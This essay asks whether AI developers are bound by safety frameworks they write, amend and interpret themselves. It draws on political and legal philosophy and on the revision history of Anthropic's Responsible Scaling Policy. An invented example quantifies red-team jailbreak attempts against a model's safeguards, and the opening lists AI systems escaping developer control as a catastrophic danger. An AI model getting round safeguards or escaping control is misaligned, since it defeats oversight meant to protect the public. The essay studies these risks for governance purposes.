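# Can an AI company be bound by a safety framework that it writes, revises and interprets itself?

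## What an AI safety framework is and who holds power over it

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do before it trains or releases a model that has them. The frameworks cover catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed. By early 2026 Anthropic and 11 other companies had frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

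AI companies write their own safety frameworks, can usually amend them, and decide what unclear wording means. Kings, central banks and governments have been in a similar position, and in each case it is uncertain how far a rule can bind a party that wrote it and may also change and interpret it.

### What a framework contains

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, divide a typical framework into four parts. The company identifies the ways its systems could cause a catastrophe, explains how it will measure whether a model has the relevant abilities, lists the safeguards required for each level of ability, and says who will make sure all this happens.

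A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes an "if-then commitment" as a company's promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the company will delay release or further development until they are. Capability X is the threshold, or tripwire. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about whether dangerous models are coming soon can still agree on what should happen if one arrives.

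Some safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, and they also filter its answers and watch for suspicious accounts. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove its refusals.

A threshold can be fairly exact. The primer's example is a model that could coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its notes suggest a person with a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 per cent. Companies' thresholds are rarely this exact. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They found that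 most thresholds rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift" with no account of what makes uplift (the extra ability a model gives its user) meaningful. One exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which refers to a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Nobody can test directly whether a model helps people build weapons, since the experiment would involve building them. Testers can instead ask volunteers to carry out a harmless laboratory task that resembles the hard steps or, much more cheaply, ask the model written questions about biology. A poor score on the questions is some evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a good score is much harder to interpret. A careful company therefore leaves a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

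### One threshold, from test result to release decision

Suppose a company publishes this rule: "If a model can give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon, we will not release it until adequate safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level." The rule and all the figures below are invented.

The company recruits 60 volunteers and gives them a harmless laboratory task. Thirty can use the model and a search engine, and the other thirty only the search engine. Twelve people in the first group finish the task, compared with six in the second.

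Before anyone looks at those numbers, the company has interpreted its rule. It has decided that the harmless task is close enough to "making a biological weapon" for the result to count. It has also decided who is a "novice". If the volunteers were biology students, a critic could say that they had too much training to count as novices, or that a real attacker would have as much. Finally, the company has decided what the model "can" do. A model that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with better prompts, extra tools or further training, so somebody must judge when the testers have tried hard enough.

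The word "significant" is also ambiguous. The success rate doubled, from 20 to 40 per cent, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −3 to 43 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with no help at all. Someone who reads "significant" as a statistician would may conclude that the company has not shown the threshold to be crossed. Someone who reads it as "large enough to matter" will worry about a doubling. The underlying question is whether the company must act only when it has shown danger or whenever it has failed to show safety. OpenAI took the cautious reading in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities.

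Suppose the invented company is also cautious and adds safeguards. Ten specialists then make 400 attempts to get forbidden advice out of the model, and three succeed, a rate of 0.75 per cent. If each attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 53 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the company reliably bans users after ten attempts, that chance drops to about 7 per cent, provided the attacker cannot open another account. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable standard for this kind of safeguard, and offer a success rate below 1 per cent as an illustration. The invented model would meet that standard with or without the bans, so a numerical standard can settle what "adequate" means, but whoever sets it can still choose a bad number.

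Real frameworks use similar words. When OpenAI announced its current version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

"Acceptable" is even harder to define, because no universal standard exists for how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, as Alaga and colleagues point out, and each developer sets its own. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" without giving a figure there. The invented company might also notice that a rival already sells a comparable model, and reason that its own release would add little to the danger. Several real frameworks allow this comparison. Google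 DeepMind's lets the company weigh the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Some frameworks go further and include an escape clause, which says when the company may depart from the rule. The Carnegie Endowment's primer defends such clauses for cases where a developer without similar commitments is about to build a more capable model.

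The company also interprets the word "release". It may decide that giving fifty selected customers access is a trial, or that the rule doesn't cover use by its own staff. An executive then approves the decision. Two companies could follow these steps in good faith with identical test results, and one would ship the model while the other held it back.

### Who writes, revises, interprets and enforces

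A rule's effect in practice depends on who has the power to write it, revise it, interpret it in a particular case, and enforce it. In a typical framework, the company holds nearly all of these powers.

Outsiders have had little part in writing AI companies' safety frameworks. When companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, they agreed that trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, should have input into the risk thresholds. But Stelling and colleagues scored almost every company 0 per cent for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent, for a reference to research and industry forums.

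Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Some revision is necessary, because the science is young and a threshold set in 2023 may turn out to be badly drawn. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, dropped a commitment to have external teams test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in many places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either set of changes. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, but it explained that change at length.

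Senior executives usually interpret the framework. At OpenAI, leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it, and a board committee can review the outcome. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or its risk committee decides. These arrangements differ in how many people can object, but all of those people are inside the company.

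Safety frameworks generally lack an external interpreter, meaning a person or body outside the company's control whose reading of the rules binds the company, as a court's would. Outside experts mostly give advice that the company may ignore. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual external audits of compliance. Anthropic also committed to an outside review roughly once a year, but only of procedure. Such a reviewer can establish that the company wrote the required risk assessment and that the right people signed it, but is not asked to judge whether the company was right to call the risk acceptable.

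The political scientist Mark Bovens offers a useful test of enforcement, which Rost (2026) applies to AI governance in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Outsiders must be able to see what the actor did, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost adds that this body should be independent, and classes AI companies' voluntary commitments as self-governance. Frameworks provide some of the information, and several let staff report violations, anonymously in Anthropic's case. However, the power to demand a justification and impose consequences lies mainly with the company's own managers and directors, except where a law now applies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

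### Three senses of "binding"

In one sense, a rule binds its author if the author is unable to break it. An AI company would be bound in this way if it could not release a model without a key held by someone else. A typical safety framework does not prevent release, because the company keeps the weights and servers and can release the model whatever the framework says.

In a weaker sense, a rule binds a company if breaking it would hurt the company. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's commitment to pause worked partly this way, because a release without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulation. They also thought Anthropic probably would not have paused. The benefits of breaking a rule can always outweigh the harm to the company, and the commercial value of releasing a leading model is very large.

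In the third sense, a company is bound if informed outsiders can tell when it has broken its rule, even though it remains free to do so and may face little consequence. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, which anyone could check. By contrast, a company that says only that it "may consider" a pause does not breach its framework if it doesn't pause.

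These senses do not always coincide in practice. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic lost some trust when it revised its policy in 2026, though changing the policy was not in itself a violation of it. More often, the consequences for a company depend on a breach being visible, since journalists, employees and regulators need something definite to point to. A company can remove that by reinterpreting or revising its framework. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, did not include them.

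### What independent assessors have found

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A score of 0 per cent means that the company does not mention the topic, 50 per cent that it addresses it moderately, with important gaps, and 100 per cent that it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. The researchers took their criteria from an earlier proposal that several of them had helped to write, which drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

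| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, as the researchers acknowledge. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance. Stronger wording therefore already exists, but most companies have not adopted it.

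The detailed scores also show where the companies keep their freedom. Most did well on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. No company scored above 50 per cent for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. Seven scored zero for internal audit. All twelve scored zero for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This is probably the most important result for anyone who hopes external review will make up for companies interpreting their own frameworks.

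These grades are for documents, so a company will score well if it writes a good framework and ignores it, and badly if it has careful habits but a thin framework. The scoring also involves judgment. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third, and Anthropic's score is for a version it has since replaced.

Much less is known about whether companies follow their frameworks. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concludes that external assessments of compliance remain limited. Most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. There is also no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. An earlier study of voluntary AI commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

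Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because tests had triggered early warnings or could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Those companies chose caution when the results were uncertain, even though it was inconvenient, so it would be wrong to treat the frameworks as empty. But the developers announced these decisions themselves, and outsiders had no comparable way to learn of a case in which a company had resolved the same doubt in its own favour.

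## The argument that no one is bound by a rule he can change or read for himself

The classic version of this argument comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a defence of undivided political authority written around the time of the English civil wars. Hobbes argues that the sovereign, the king or assembly that holds this authority, is not subject to the country's laws. A sovereign can make and repeal laws, so he can free himself from any law that troubles him by repealing it, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Hobbes concludes that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Rousseau later made the similar point that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future, in a line that opens Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988).

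This argument from revision applies only to rules the sovereign makes. Hobbes thought the sovereign still had to obey God and the laws of nature. Similarly, an AI company that can rewrite its safety framework still has to obey the criminal law.

The argument assumes that someone who can free himself from a rule is already free of it, which is doubtful. A tenant who can leave at a month's notice still owes rent until he gives notice and the month runs out. Similarly, a company's framework remains in force until the company amends it, and the amendment may need a vote and a public explanation, as when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The power to repeal a rule therefore weakens it most when the author can use that power easily and quietly.

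### Why a ban on repeal would not be enough

Even if an author gives up the power of repeal altogether, another of Hobbes's arguments still applies, although he made it for a different purpose. Hobbes says that a law consists in its meaning rather than its letters, and that every law needs interpretation. Short laws can be misread because a word or two can have several meanings, and long laws because they contain more words to dispute. Somebody has to settle the meaning, and Hobbes insists that the sovereign must choose who does. Otherwise "the Interpreter becomes the Legislator", because a crafty judge could give the law a sense that the sovereign never intended.

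Hobbes meant this as a warning against independent judges, but it applies equally to an author who interprets his own rule. If whoever interprets a law in effect makes it, then that author is still making the rule, even if he has sworn not to change a word. Hobbes comes close to saying this himself when he writes that the sovereign can remove an apparent contradiction between laws "by interpretation, or alteration", as though either would do.

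A story in the book of Daniel is a good test of this argument from interpretation. Spinoza cited it to show that even the kings of Persia could not repeal established laws, and the social theorist Jon Elster reprints the passage in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). King Darius signs an unalterable decree that anyone who petitions any god or man except the king during the next thirty days will be thrown to the lions. His officials then catch Daniel praying. Darius spends the day looking for a way to save him, but in the evening the officials remind him that nobody can change the decree, and he gives in. If Darius alone had decided what the decree meant, he could have kept the wording and ruled that it did not cover daily prayers. The decree constrained him because other people could read it too, and he did not feel able to overrule them.

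A company can reinterpret the word "significant" in its framework, which Darius could not do with "petition" in his decree. After a small laboratory trial like the invented one, it can call the difference between the two groups too uncertain to count as significant, and then release the model without changing the framework's wording.

Interpretation is in one respect a bigger problem than revision. An amendment leaves two texts that anyone can compare, as with xAI's change from "would" to "may", whereas a new reading may leave only an internal memo. A ban on amendment also makes a company more tempted to reinterpret a badly drafted rule, since it has no other way to avoid following it. However, the argument from interpretation, though strong against vague rules, is much weaker against exact ones, because their wording limits how they can be read. A company that puts a model's weights on the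 internet for anyone to download cannot plausibly claim that it hasn't released the model.

### Partial judges and parchment barriers

Hobbes's reasoning would apply even to a perfectly honest ruler, but John Locke was more worried about bias. In *Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, and that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it. Lawyers express this principle as *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or no one should be judge in his own case. Hobbes accepted it for ordinary people, writing that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause". The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule quotes that line in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the main modern attack on the maxim. Locke refused to exempt the sovereign, since "absolute monarchs are but men". He thought people were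 better off with no government than under an absolute monarch, because without government a man who judges wrongly at least has to answer to everyone else.

An impartial judge may still not be enough. Locke adds that people are often negligent about other men's cases, and that a correct judgment needs power behind it because wrongdoers will resist if they can.

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), written while the American states were deciding whether to ratify the US Constitution, James Madison argues that marking the precise boundaries of each branch of government in a constitution is not enough to keep the branches within them. He calls such boundaries "parchment barriers" and gives evidence from two states. Virginia's constitution declared that the branches must be separate, but judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their livelihood, and some of them for their jobs.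 According to Thomas Jefferson, who had been governor, the legislature had often decided cases that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, a Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to compare the government's conduct with the state's constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed.

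Two states are a small sample, and Madison picked them to support his case. He also conceded that some of Pennsylvania's breaches had to do with the war. But the examples show legislatures ignoring written limits when the people who might have objected depended on the legislature.

Alexander Hamilton's remedy was to rely on judges, and he wrote in *Federalist 78* that limits on a legislature can be preserved in practice "no other way than through the medium of the courts ...". He wanted those judges to have permanent tenure, because judges who needed reappointment would try to please whoever reappointed them. But according to Teaching American History's edition of *Federalist 78*, he was not claiming that the courts had ultimate authority to interpret the Constitution.

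Hamilton's argument does not fully apply to AI companies. He argued that a legislature should not judge its own powers because the people wrote the constitution and legislators are only their agents, who cannot rewrite their instructions. A company that writes its own framework is not an agent following someone else's instructions. A board that imposed a framework on its executives would be closer to Hamilton's model, but only if the executives could not persuade the board to change it.

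### Whether a private reading can be wrong

An author can misread his own rule only if the rule has a correct reading. A puzzle in the philosophy of language casts doubt on whether it does. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that, with enough ingenuity, one can interpret a rule so that any action accords with it. Saul Kripke used simple arithmetic to develop the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

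Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have said 5. Your past sums can't show which operation you meant, because they all involved smaller numbers and fit both. Remembering that you learned to add by counting doesn't help, since the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

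Safety frameworks raise this difficulty in practice. If each new model is more capable than the last, a company's past decisions about what counts as "significant" help all concern weaker models. Those decisions are consistent with several rules that give different answers for the new model. The company can pick a rule that permits release and sincerely believe that it is applying the old standard.

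Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, with no independent way to check that today's sensation is the same as last week's. Whatever seems right to him will be right, which for Wittgenstein meant that the word "right" has no use here. If he consults his own memory, he is like someone who buys a second copy of the morning paper to make sure that the first was true. Kripke concluded that the possibility of error comes from other people. We say that someone is adding correctly when his answers agree with ours, and we cannot say this of a person considered entirely alone. On this view, an author who is the only permitted reader of his rule can neither keep nor break it.

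Many philosophers reject Kripke's account. John McDowell, and separately Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, replied in 1984 that Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that following a rule always requires an interpretation. People who have learned to use signposts follow them without interpreting them, and they can still go the wrong way.

Whoever is right about Wittgenstein, a company is rarely in the diarist's position. It writes in a public language and does not decide what "release" or "external" means, so competent readers can tell when it has misused those words. It comes much closer to the diarist's position when it promises to keep risk "acceptable" without giving a figure. Even then, it can publish how it applied the word in earlier cases, so that outsiders can compare later uses with those. The company can be wrong about its own rule only if there are other readers, but those readers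 need no official authority.

### Procedures and promises

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that Hobbes had misunderstood what a lawmaker is. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that a legislature exists only through rules about who belongs to it and how it must act. If all the members of Parliament were at a party and shouted their approval of a measure, it would not become law. Parliament cannot ignore the rules of procedure, because it has to follow them to repeal anything, including those rules.

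It is harder to say whether a legislature can also limit its successors. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law, 2005) compares this to asking whether God can make a stone that he cannot lift. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A legislature with "continuing" omnipotence can do anything at any time except permanently limit itself. A legislature with "self-embracing" omnipotence can limit itself, after which it is no longer omnipotent. The paper reports that British courts treat Parliament's power as continuing, although Parliament can arguably impose stricter procedures on itself.

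An AI company could do something similar. Its framework might provide that no amendment takes effect until the board has approved it and thirty days have passed since publication. If executives quietly edited the web page, the framework would not change. This is a good reply to the argument from revision. But courts can, within limits, decide what Parliament's procedures require. If a company's executives decide for themselves that an edit is a "clarification" and needs no vote, the problem of interpretation returns.

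Another reply draws on promises. Hobbes says that a man bound to himself *only* is not bound, but a promise is made to someone else. A man who has promised to repay a friend cannot cancel the debt by changing his mind, because only the friend can release him. Locke similarly says that a magistrate may pardon a crime, but only the victim can give up the claim to compensation. Locke also thought that promises bind without a court to enforce them, so two men on a desert island must keep their bargains.

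If a safety framework is a promise, the company's power to edit the document does not cancel the obligation. But it is often unclear who received the promise. A customer with a contract can object to a breach and refuse to release the company from its obligation, but a framework addressed to the whole world has no such recipient. A company that reserves the right to amend its framework may also have promised only to follow whichever version is current. The recipient also needs some say over what the promise meant, because otherwise the company can interpret it to require less.

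### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. This is the standard example of precommitment, a step taken now that makes a later change of mind impossible or hard to act on.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the ability to bind oneself can be valuable. One of his examples is a corporation's "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts. Another example is a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can promise silence, but the kidnapper cannot hold him to it once he is free. The victim can make the promise credible by confessing to something shameful, or by doing something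 shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks.

In *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of his book, Elster explains that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency, where they will later have reason to abandon the plan that is best today. They may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. An AI company could give an outside body a key needed to release its models, or deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks its rule.

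Elster once treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, but he changed his mind. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He points out that even Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, put wax in his rowers' ears. Today's executives might likewise use a safety framework mainly to control their staff or their successors.

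Precommitment also requires somebody to know when to hold firm. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Their job was fairly easy because he had told them in advance what he would say and why they should ignore it. A company's staff have a harder task. Executives who say that a threshold was badly drawn may have learned something since they wrote it, or may find it inconvenient because of a rival's new model, and they could give the same explanation in either case. A commitment can also be too strict, and Law warns that a government that binds itself absolutely may hobble itself permanently.

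None of these examples proves Hobbes wrong about people who are bound only to themselves, because precommitment works by giving someone or something else the power to constrain the person who makes it. Ulysses could not control the rope or the crew once he had given the order, and the kidnapper keeps the damaging secret whatever his victim later wants.

### What a public text can do without a judge

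A published rule can have some effect even if nobody has the authority to rule on it. Hobbes himself thought that anyone could find out whether an act was a crime by consulting the public registers of written law. Madison had doubts about written limits, but he believed that clear ones made a difference. He thought the powers of the executive and the courts were easier to define than those of the legislature, so any attempt by either branch to take more power would "immediately betray and defeat" itself. Pennsylvania's censors could establish breaches because the text was definite enough for them to check whether bills had been printed in advance.

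When a rule's author breaks it, the consequences depend on whether anyone who notices can harm him. Economists who study central banks have modelled how fear of losing a good reputation can keep a policymaker to a promise. Law, drawing on the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, notes that this fear has not always stopped rulers from breaking their word, particularly when their regime's survival was at stake.

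### When judging one's own case makes sense

Vermeule calls the maxim against judging one's own case a half-truth, because American public law routinely departs from it. Legislators set their own salaries and in many states draw their own districts. A federal judge decides whether she is too biased to hear a case, subject only to deferential review. Many agencies write rules, investigate suspected breaches, prosecute them and then decide the cases.

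He thinks there are often good reasons for this. People with a stake in a decision tend to know more about it and work harder at it. Outside judges cost money and cause delay. An outsider with power over an institution may also use that power to control it. When the framers of the US Constitution discussed who should pay members of Congress, Madison thought it "indecent" for legislators to set their own pay. But if the states paid them, the states would have a hold over them, since, as Hamilton put it, "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid". The framers let Congress set its own pay, partly because voters could see the amount.

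Much of this applies to AI companies. The people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it, and outside experts who know nearly as much may have ties to the industry. Hamilton's remark is also a warning about outside reviewers whom the company pays.

But Vermeule defends self-judging only when there are other protections. A president who pardons his accomplices can face impeachment, and a chamber of Congress needs a two-thirds vote to expel a member. Vermeule argues that someone designing an institution should ask what protections already exist and add more as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. By that test, the case for an outside check on AI companies is fairly strong. A company's judgment that a catastrophic risk is acceptable is hard to inspect, and the public cannot vote its executives out, whereas voters can see a legislator's salary and remove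 him for it.

One of Vermeule's own examples also supports this argument. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments there are no referees, and each player calls the balls that land on her side. This saves the cost of referees, and it works tolerably well because a player who cheats can expect her opponent to cheat in return. It breaks down late in the match, when the points matter most and little time is left to retaliate. A company deciding whether to release its most valuable model is in a similar position, except that the public has no comparable decisions to make and so cannot retaliate in kind.

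### Who binds the external interpreter?

If an external interpreter has the last word on a company's framework, nobody reviews that interpreter's decisions, including its decisions about how far its own authority extends. Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1816 that the final right of decision must rest somewhere and is open to abuse wherever it rests. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the same point against letting courts strike down legislation. Waldron argues that unless appeals go on forever, some institution will make the final decision, and it will then be judging whether its own view is acceptable. Vermeule, who quotes both men, agrees that a supreme court judges its own case as much as a legislature does.

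This refutes the idea that an external interpreter would eliminate self-judging, but the choice of judge still matters. A company that interprets its own framework can also rewrite it, release the model and profit from the release, while even a court that misreads the framework can do none of these things. Hamilton defended judges in much the same way, arguing that they control neither the army nor the budget, that they depend on the executive to carry out their judgments, and that "strict rules and precedents" limit their discretion. He added that if the danger of judges imposing their own wishes proved anything, it would prove that there should be no separate judges at all.

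No single institution has to have the final say on what a rule means, either. Vermeule describes a system in which Congress and the courts each decide constitutional questions for themselves and neither can bind the other, which he calls putting several foxes in charge of several henhouses. He doubts that rivalry between institutions reliably produces good results. But when one institution reads a rule in its own favor, another can at least give a contrary reading.

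Much then depends on who can dismiss the interpreter. In Arizona, an independent commission draws the electoral districts so that legislators do not draw their own. In 2011 the governor and the state senate removed the commission's chair, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Vermeule cites this as evidence that politicians may undo an independent body when they dislike its results, and adds that the threat alone will make such bodies cautious. But the state's supreme court reinstated the chair within weeks. It ruled that the governor, who could not dismiss its judges, had not shown the grounds that the law required for the removal.

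## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a company revises its own commitments

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so the policy's history shows how one company has used its power to revise its own rules. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes, gives reasons for most of them, and provides marked-up copies of several versions (Anthropic, 2026).

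| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels and implies a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Reorganises the levels, doubles the interval between tests, widens the escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the one for automated AI research in two |
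| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the implied pause and introduces Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Redefine two thresholds, change the rules for Risk Reports, add to the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Version 3.4 still seems to have been current on 12 November 2026, when Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) found no entry later than August on Anthropic's policy page.

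### The implied pause and its escape clause

The first version sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic placed the models of 2023 at ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, would be at ASL-3 and would need stronger safeguards. The company would have to wait if those safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) reprints the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outpaces the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

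That version also had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but it would consult governments first. Version 2.0 made loosening them much easier. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if another leading developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, putting the world at serious risk. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

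The wider clause also gave Anthropic more to interpret. Most people could recognise an emergency involving a rogue state, but to decide whether a rival's safeguards were "equivalent", Anthropic would have had to judge largely private systems while it had a commercial reason to find the safeguards inadequate.

### The amendments of 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic released version 2.0, it disclosed that a review of its first year under the policy had found four places where it had not met the policy's exact requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without amending the policy, which it was required to do on one reading. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to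 establish the required margin, which was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of being dangerous.

Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it disclosed a three-day delay that few outsiders would otherwise have learned about. But in three of the four cases, the remedy included changing the policy. In the new version, Anthropic allowed six months between tests, removed the ambiguity about replacing them, and acknowledged that testers could not yet predict the margin with confidence. Each change is defensible, since rushed tests are often bad. Still, the company missed a deadline and then gave itself a longer one, which is a small example of the argument from revision.

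Version 2.0 also dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which was meant to ensure that the company knew what the next level of danger looked like before it built models close to that level. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), published in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company had not kept the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of those thresholds. The main version history did not mention that the promise had been dropped, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

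Another amendment, to the ASL-3 security standard, took effect about a week before the release. The standard is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control from the threats it covers. Version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general, as well as insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic logged this as a minor revision.

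The change is short, but it matters because people inside the company had disagreed about what the standard required. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), some staff thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others had always had a lower bar in mind. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, thinks the higher bar was unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but the company chose the easier reading just before it first had to meet the standard.

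The same release also provides an example of Anthropic interpreting its policy in a way that was inconvenient for the company. Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 could help novices make biological weapons, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

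### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the company's argument for dropping this commitment, which is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

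The policy now has two lists for each capability threshold. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The other recommends what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it promises to aim to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

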